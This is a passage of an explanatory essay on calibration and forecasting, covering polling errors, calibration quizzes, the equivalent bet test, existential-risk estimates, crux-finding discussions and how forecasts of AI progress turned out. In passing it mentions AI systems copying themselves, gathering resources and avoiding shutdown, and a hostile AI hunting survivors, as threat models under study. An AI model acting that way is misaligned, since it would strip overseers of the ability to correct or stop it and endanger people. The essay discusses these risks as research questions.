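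Much of the disagreement was about whether polling errors would be correlated across states. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning each of three states and loses the election only by losing all three. The chance of losing is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if the errors are independent, but 20% if one error affects all three states equally. Polls underestimated Trump in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, so modellers who had allowed for shared errors had good reason to be less surprised.

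A single election can count against a model. Trump's win was 14 to 15 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the *Huffington Post*'s. According to *Election surprise, and Three ways of thinking about probability* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calibrated forecasts must sometimes miss, but forecasters should still investigate a miss as investigators examine a plane crash. Pollsters did so in 2017 and found that many voters had decided late and that some state polls had included too many graduates without correcting for it.

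People may also avoid probabilities because they fear looking weak. Galef debated this in May 2018 with Annie Duke, a former professional poker player. They also discussed "defensive decision-making", or choosing whatever will attract the least blame if things go badly. Duke's book *Thinking in Bets* opens with the last seconds of the 2015 Super Bowl, when the Seattle coach Pete Carroll called for a pass near the goal line, an opponent caught it, and Seattle lost. Commentators called it one of the worst decisions in the sport's history, although opponents had intercepted only about 2% of such passes over the previous 15 seasons. Carroll would probably have faced less criticism if he had chosen the more usual running play and lost, whichever play had the better chance. Duke told GQ that she learns faster when she is less afraid of being wrong.

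The fear of looking weak is partly justified. In a 2012 paper by Cameron Anderson, Moore and two colleagues, people who overrated their abilities gained status in groups, because others took their confidence for competence. But in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found in 2018 that people did not think less of advisers who gave probabilities or ranges, though they did think less of advisers who said they were "not sure". When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

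In *The Scout Mindset*, Galef similarly distinguishes being sure of one's claims from being self-assured. Her example is Jeff Bezos, who told early Amazon investors that they would probably lose their money and still persuaded many of them. A person who says "I'd put this at 30%, and here is why" may therefore lose little by being honest. But the studies tested people's reactions to advice, and a politician facing an election might do worse.

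### Galef's quiz, Mr Spock and the equivalent bet

*The Scout Mindset* includes forty trivia questions for readers to test their calibration. Readers choose one of two answers to each question and mark how sure they are, from 55% to 95%. They then count how many answers were right at each level of confidence. Galef calls perfect calibration an abstract ideal that nobody reaches, and says that answering more questions makes the results more informative.

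A reader who is 20 points overconfident will probably find out from forty questions, but the gap of 4.3 points among Moore's untrained forecasters would be too small to distinguish from luck. Over the whole quiz, luck typically moves the gap between confidence and accuracy by six or seven points. A reader who uses the five confidence levels equally has only eight answers at each, so someone who says 95% but is right 85% of the time still has a 27% chance of getting all eight right.

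Galef applied the same method to Mr Spock, the *Star Trek* character who is supposed to be perfectly logical. She searched the scripts for predictions in which he indicated how confident he was and found 23 with a clear outcome. Events he called impossible happened 83% of the time, while those he called more than 99.5% likely happened 17% of the time. Each percentage is based on only a few cases, and scriptwriters have an obvious reason to let the crew beat the odds. The tally is still a funny illustration of how Spock's errors never make him less confident, and anyone can repeat the exercise with a colleague's emails or their own.

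People need to put a number on their confidence before they can check it, because "pretty sure" might mean 70% or 95%. To find that number, Galef uses the equivalent bet test, which she adapted from Hubbard. Suppose a woman says she is 90% sure that her new flat will be ready by 1 June. She imagines choosing between a bet that wins her $1,000 if the flat is ready by then and one that wins her $1,000 if she draws a marked ball from a box of 20.

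| Marked balls | Chance of winning from the box | Her preference | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90% | The box | She is less than 90% sure |
| 12 | 60% | The flat | She is more than 60% sure |
| 15 | 75% | The box | She is less than 75% sure |
| 14 | 70% | Neither | She is about 70% sure |

If she gives up her old flat from 1 June, she now sees a 30% chance of having nowhere to live, three times what her first answer implied. Because both bets pay the same prize, a general dislike of gambling shouldn't affect the result. But the prize itself can distort it. If the $1,000 would be most useful for a hotel when the flat is late, she has a reason to prefer the box however likely the flat is to be ready.

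Hubbard also uses the test for ranges. A manager who says she is 90% sure that a project will cost between $2 million and $3 million can compare a bet on that range with a spinner that wins 90% of the time. If she prefers the spinner, her range is too narrow, and she should widen it until she has no preference. Hubbard reports that most people prefer the spinner at first, which fits Moore's findings on overprecision.

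The test can show people what they believe, but not whether the belief is accurate. If the builder finishes only 40% of his flats on time, the woman who settled on 70% is still too confident. The box of balls won't show her this, so she would do better to ask about his previous jobs.

### Whether practice carries over to real forecasts

People can improve their calibration on trivia, but older studies gave limited reason to expect the improvement to carry over to other tasks. Moore and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of training and then 22 one-hour test sessions. Most of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over to some similar tasks but not to others. In a 2000 study by Eric Stone and Ryan Opel, feedback on people's own confidence improved their calibration but not their discrimination,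 while teaching them about the subject, art history, improved discrimination but not calibration. A trivia quiz with feedback on confidence therefore shouldn't be expected to make anyone better at telling which events will happen.

Hubbard reports that most of the people he trains become well calibrated on trivia questions within a day. He sells this training, and doing well on more trivia doesn't show that people will be well calibrated at work. His appearance on Clearer Thinking's *Measuring everything that matters* (2024) also touched on which kinds of calibration training work.

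The tournament is better evidence that training can carry over, because it assigned the training at random and then tested people on real events for months. The hour of training included a quiz much like Galef's, in which people stated their confidence in their answers and then saw how accurate they were, but it also covered base rates, averaging and statistical models. Moore and colleagues could not tell which parts helped, so the result supports the whole course and not the quiz alone. The volunteers also kept receiving scores on their forecasts, unlike someone who takes a quiz once and goes back to work.

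## Forecasts and arguments about the far future and AI

Nobody alive today will find out whether a forecast for the year 2300 was right, and the experts Tetlock studied did little better than chance when forecasting three to five years ahead. Galef raised these objections with two researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024. In 2016 she and Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed whether speculating about the far future has any point, given the experts' record. In 2018 she and Anders Sandberg discussed the related worry that nobody can predict or steer the far future.

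### Planning without a detailed forecast

In their papers, the two men answer the objection by reducing how much anyone has to predict. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), written with Max Daniel, divides the path to extinction into three steps: a catastrophe has to start, spread across the world, and then kill the survivors. If the chances of these steps are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves the total. A planner can therefore reduce the risk at the last step without knowing how the first will happen. For example, ways of growing food without sunlight would help after a huge eruption, an asteroid strike or a nuclear war.

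This works well for disasters that do their damage in similar ways. It works less well for AI, because a hostile system, unlike a volcano, could hunt for survivors. Preventing an AI catastrophe also requires some idea of what future systems will be like, and according to the objection, people can't make that kind of forecast.

In a 2015 paper, *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, Cotton-Barratt argued that when timing is uncertain, people should favour work on risks that might arrive early, because fewer people will have worked on them by then. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years, when 100 people will have worked on safety, and a 90% chance that it arrives in forty years, when 10,000 will have. If the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the size of the field, one more person today does about 11 times as much expected good in the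 early case than in the late one (0.1/100 against 0.9/10,000). The conclusion depends on the field growing and on early researchers not wasting their effort on the wrong kind of system.

The far future is hard to steer because most things people do now will have faded or had unpredictable effects in a thousand years. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. Someone who prevents it this century doesn't need to know what later generations will do, only that they will exist.

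But the size of the benefit depends on a long-range forecast, as the philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out. If the risk of extinction were one in six in every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to six. The gain is enormous only if later centuries are much safer than this one, and no one has a track record of predicting that.

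People can sometimes foresee a danger and still get its timing badly wrong. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C, which is high by modern estimates but not absurd. He also expected the rise to take thousands of years and thought a warmer world would be pleasant, so readers at the time could have learned from him what to measure, but not when to act or whether to worry.

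### Ord on estimating existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. In December 2021, Galef and the philosopher Toby Ord discussed how to estimate the probability of such risks and which ones he considered underrated or overrated. His book *The Precipice* (2020) gives a probability for each main risk. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that he put the total risk for the coming century at one in six.

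The figures for natural risks have the best evidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. At Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century, it would be 82%. One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so survival may be weaker evidence than it seems. The fossil record provides separate evidence. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which also implies a risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century.

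No such record exists for technologies that nobody has built yet. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, more than half of his total. He started from surveys in which AI researchers gave roughly even odds that AI systems would outperform humans at almost every task within the century. His figure therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe once such systems exist, and that number is a judgement. Someone who accepted the surveys but thought one in fifty more reasonable would put the risk from AI at 1%. Ord wrote that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

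Decisions may not need much more precision than that. According to Rationally Speaking, an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman on the "common-sense case" for reducing existential risk came up in the conversation with Ord. Shulman's case leaves out future generations. If a US agency will spend $4 million to save one American life, saving 330 million is worth about $1,300 trillion. Reducing a one-in-six risk by a hundredth of its size would then be worth $2.2 trillion, and reducing a 1% risk by the same proportion would still be worth about $130 billion. Because this case counts only people alive now, it answers much of the objection Galef had put to Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg, though it still assumes that someone knows how to achieve the reduction.

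### Whether to round tiny risks down to zero

Galef and the philosopher Amanda Askell discussed risks with probabilities far below one in six, so small that it is tempting to ignore them. They started with Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. According to Rationally Speaking's *Amanda Askell on "Pascal's Wager and other low risks with high stakes"* (2017), Askell isn't religious but argues that the wager is much harder to rebut than most people think.

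A simple rebuttal would be to treat any sufficiently small probability as zero, but the answer then depends on how one divides up the risk. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. A driver who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of death on each trip will face a 1% chance over 10,000 trips. Likewise, a 1% risk of catastrophe disappears if an analyst splits it into 10,000 scenarios and rounds each one down. Applying the cut-off only to the total risk would avoid this, but people would have to agree on which risks to add together.

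Refusing ever to round a tiny probability down to zero makes people easy to exploit. Galef and Askell also discussed whether to allow for the chance of being scammed. A stranger might promise a trillion dollars tomorrow in return for $10 today, and if the target gives him even a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest, the offer looks worth $1,000. If the target is more doubtful, the stranger can promise more. A sensible response is to let the probability fall as the promise grows, since hardly anyone who promises a larger sum could pay it. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, a bigger promise makes the offer no better.

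They also asked whether it matters how measurable a risk is. Astronomers can count large asteroids, but a tiny risk estimate for a new technology usually comes from a theoretical argument that might contain a mistake. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand worked through the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Such a flaw occurred in 1954, when the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert.

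These puzzles about very small probabilities matter less for AI than they might seem to, because a danger that someone puts at 1% or 10% is too likely to round down to zero. The chance that one person's work or donation will prevent a catastrophe is very small, but so is the chance that one person's vote will decide an election.

### Galef's dinners and the search for cruxes

Galef approached AI mainly by asking why informed people disagree about it. In 2017 she was working part-time on a project she had thought up herself and Open Philanthropy had hired her to do. She told Wiblin that she picked questions that bear on how to improve the world and on which thoughtful experts have different models. Her first example was whether superintelligent AI is on the horizon and, if it comes, how likely a good outcome is. Others were San Francisco's housing crisis and whether ending mass incarceration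 is feasible or desirable.

She held the discussions, which she sometimes called "un-debates", over dinner. She invited people from technology, finance, government and the media who had money or influence but no expertise in the subject. The guests' task was to find the cruxes, the underlying beliefs that, if changed, would change someone's view on the larger question. For example, an engineer might think superintelligent AI is far off because she expects present methods to stall. That expectation is a crux if evidence that they won't stall would change her mind, rather than lead her to find another reason for the same conclusion.

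The Center for Applied Rationality taught a more formal version called double crux, in which two people look for one belief that would change both their minds. Galef had dropped the aim of reaching agreement because she thought people trying to persuade someone miss important details about why that person believes what they do, and so make irrelevant arguments. She suspected that even someone whose real goal was persuasion would change more minds by trying to understand the other person's model. She called this a hunch, and said the project was "far from an RCT" (a randomised controlled trial).

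Wiblin doubted that most disagreements have a crux. He said people form their judgement from thousands of experiences and end up with worldviews that differ in many small ways, so that "no single brushstroke makes the painting." Galef conceded that there is rarely a single belief that, if changed, would completely reverse both people's views. At her most recent dinner, guests discussed whether technology companies' hold over people's attention is a serious threat, and found three or four major cruxes. Changing their minds about any one of these would at least have made them less confident in their views.

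Some of those cruxes were about facts. Galef doubted the data connecting apps with depression and anxiety, and said that solid evidence would make her take the problem much more seriously. Others were about values, and more data couldn't settle them. Galef thought that people who knew the effects and still chose to keep using an app weren't being harmed, while another guest thought the technology had corrupted those users' ability to judge.

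The Forecasting Research Institute later tested the idea on AI and got results closer to Wiblin's view. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At first, the typical worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the typical sceptic gave 0.1%. After weeks of discussion, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Both sides also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The best one was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

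The exercise located much of the disagreement, as Galef had wanted her dinners to do. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group at 40%. The groups differed far more about how soon such outcomes could happen than about whether they could.

In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord identified a similar crux on whether AI could drive its own improvement. He thinks the answer largely depends on whether progress comes mostly from many small gains, which current models may manage, or from rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce. He thinks people should consider a broad range of arrival dates and spread their efforts across them. But he agrees with part of Cotton-Barratt's argument, since he sees work aimed at early arrival as more concrete and more neglected.

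Galef gave no date or probability of her own for superintelligent AI in the 2017 interview, and a general web search turns up none elsewhere. She said she might move her time and resources to one particular global catastrophic risk if she became much more convinced that it was "imminent and likely". Until then she preferred to improve influential people's reasoning, which could help in many possible futures. Asked where her career would be in five or ten years, she answered only for five, saying that no one knew what the world would look like in ten.

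### Whether robots will replace white-collar workers

Galef's 2021 interview with Tetlock also covered how superforecasters would approach the question of whether robots will replace white-collar workers. Nobody could score an answer to that question as worded. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock breaks such questions into smaller ones with clear answers, so that a forecaster can start each from a base rate, as with the question about Greece and the eurozone.

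A forecaster in 2021 might have asked whether US employment in accounting and bookkeeping would fall by a quarter within ten years. One comparison is with bank tellers. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s, but the number of tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Teller jobs declined only later, as customers moved online. Based on that history, the forecaster might start with a low probability, perhaps 20%, then ask whether the new software does a few of an accountant's tasks, as a cash machine does for a teller, or nearly all of them.

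Tetlock also recommends clusters of short-range questions that together bear on a big one. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a steep fall in accounting jobs at 20%. The forecaster also thinks there is a 60% chance that software will be closing large firms' monthly books unaided by 2024 if the fall is coming, and only a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing the software do this by 2024 should raise the estimate of a steep fall to 43%, and not seeing it should lower the estimate to 11%. The forecaster gets feedback within three years. However, no one can score the two conditional probabilities until the big question has an answer, and people who disagree about AI will often disagree about them as well.

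In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that this happens within the century. The assumption makes the dates look more definite than they are. Someone who gives a 70% chance of it happening by 2100 and names 2047 is giving a 35% chance by 2047. The milestone also concerns only what AI can do, and employers could replace many workers well before AI can do every such job, or keep them long after.

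### How long-range and AI forecasts have turned out

In a 2023 paper, Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change. The experts had given probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, even at long range, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy on border changes also fell faster the further ahead the experts forecast.

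So long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless, and knowledge of the subject sometimes helps. But the researchers chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. In any 25-year period most countries neither build nuclear weapons nor lose territory, so a forecaster can do well by expecting little change. The participants weren't superforecasters, and AI, unlike the subjects they forecast, has not changed slowly.

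The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament dealt with AI directly. Karger, an economist who helped run it, discusses its design and results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for several months, with prizes for persuading others. Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The two groups' median answers remained far apart.

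| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| The same, caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction, caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters' record on short-range political questions is a reason to take their estimates seriously, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish a 0.38% chance from a 3% chance. The experts' estimates are subject to selection bias, because people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

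When the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, but both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that by 2025 an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

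Four questions are not much evidence, especially when anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four. The results also do not prove the experts right about extinction, since a system can be good at mathematics without being dangerous. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of the long-range risks. But the sceptics in the later study had based much of their case on slow progress, and these misses are a good reason to question that part of it.

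Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and it was 94% by September.

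The revenue forecast was wrong by months, and the FrontierMath forecast by a factor of three. Todd's period also covers only a single burst of progress, so it can't show how superforecasters would do if AI slowed down. Still, superforecasters erred in the same direction in both tests, even though they had seen several years of rapid progress by the second. One likely reason is that they usually start from how often things have changed in the past. This works well for wars and elections, where little usually changes by the deadline, but badly for AI, where progress has repeatedly departed from its past trend. Their median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms top professionals is therefore more likely to be too late than too early, though we can't infer by how many years from errors about revenue and test scores.
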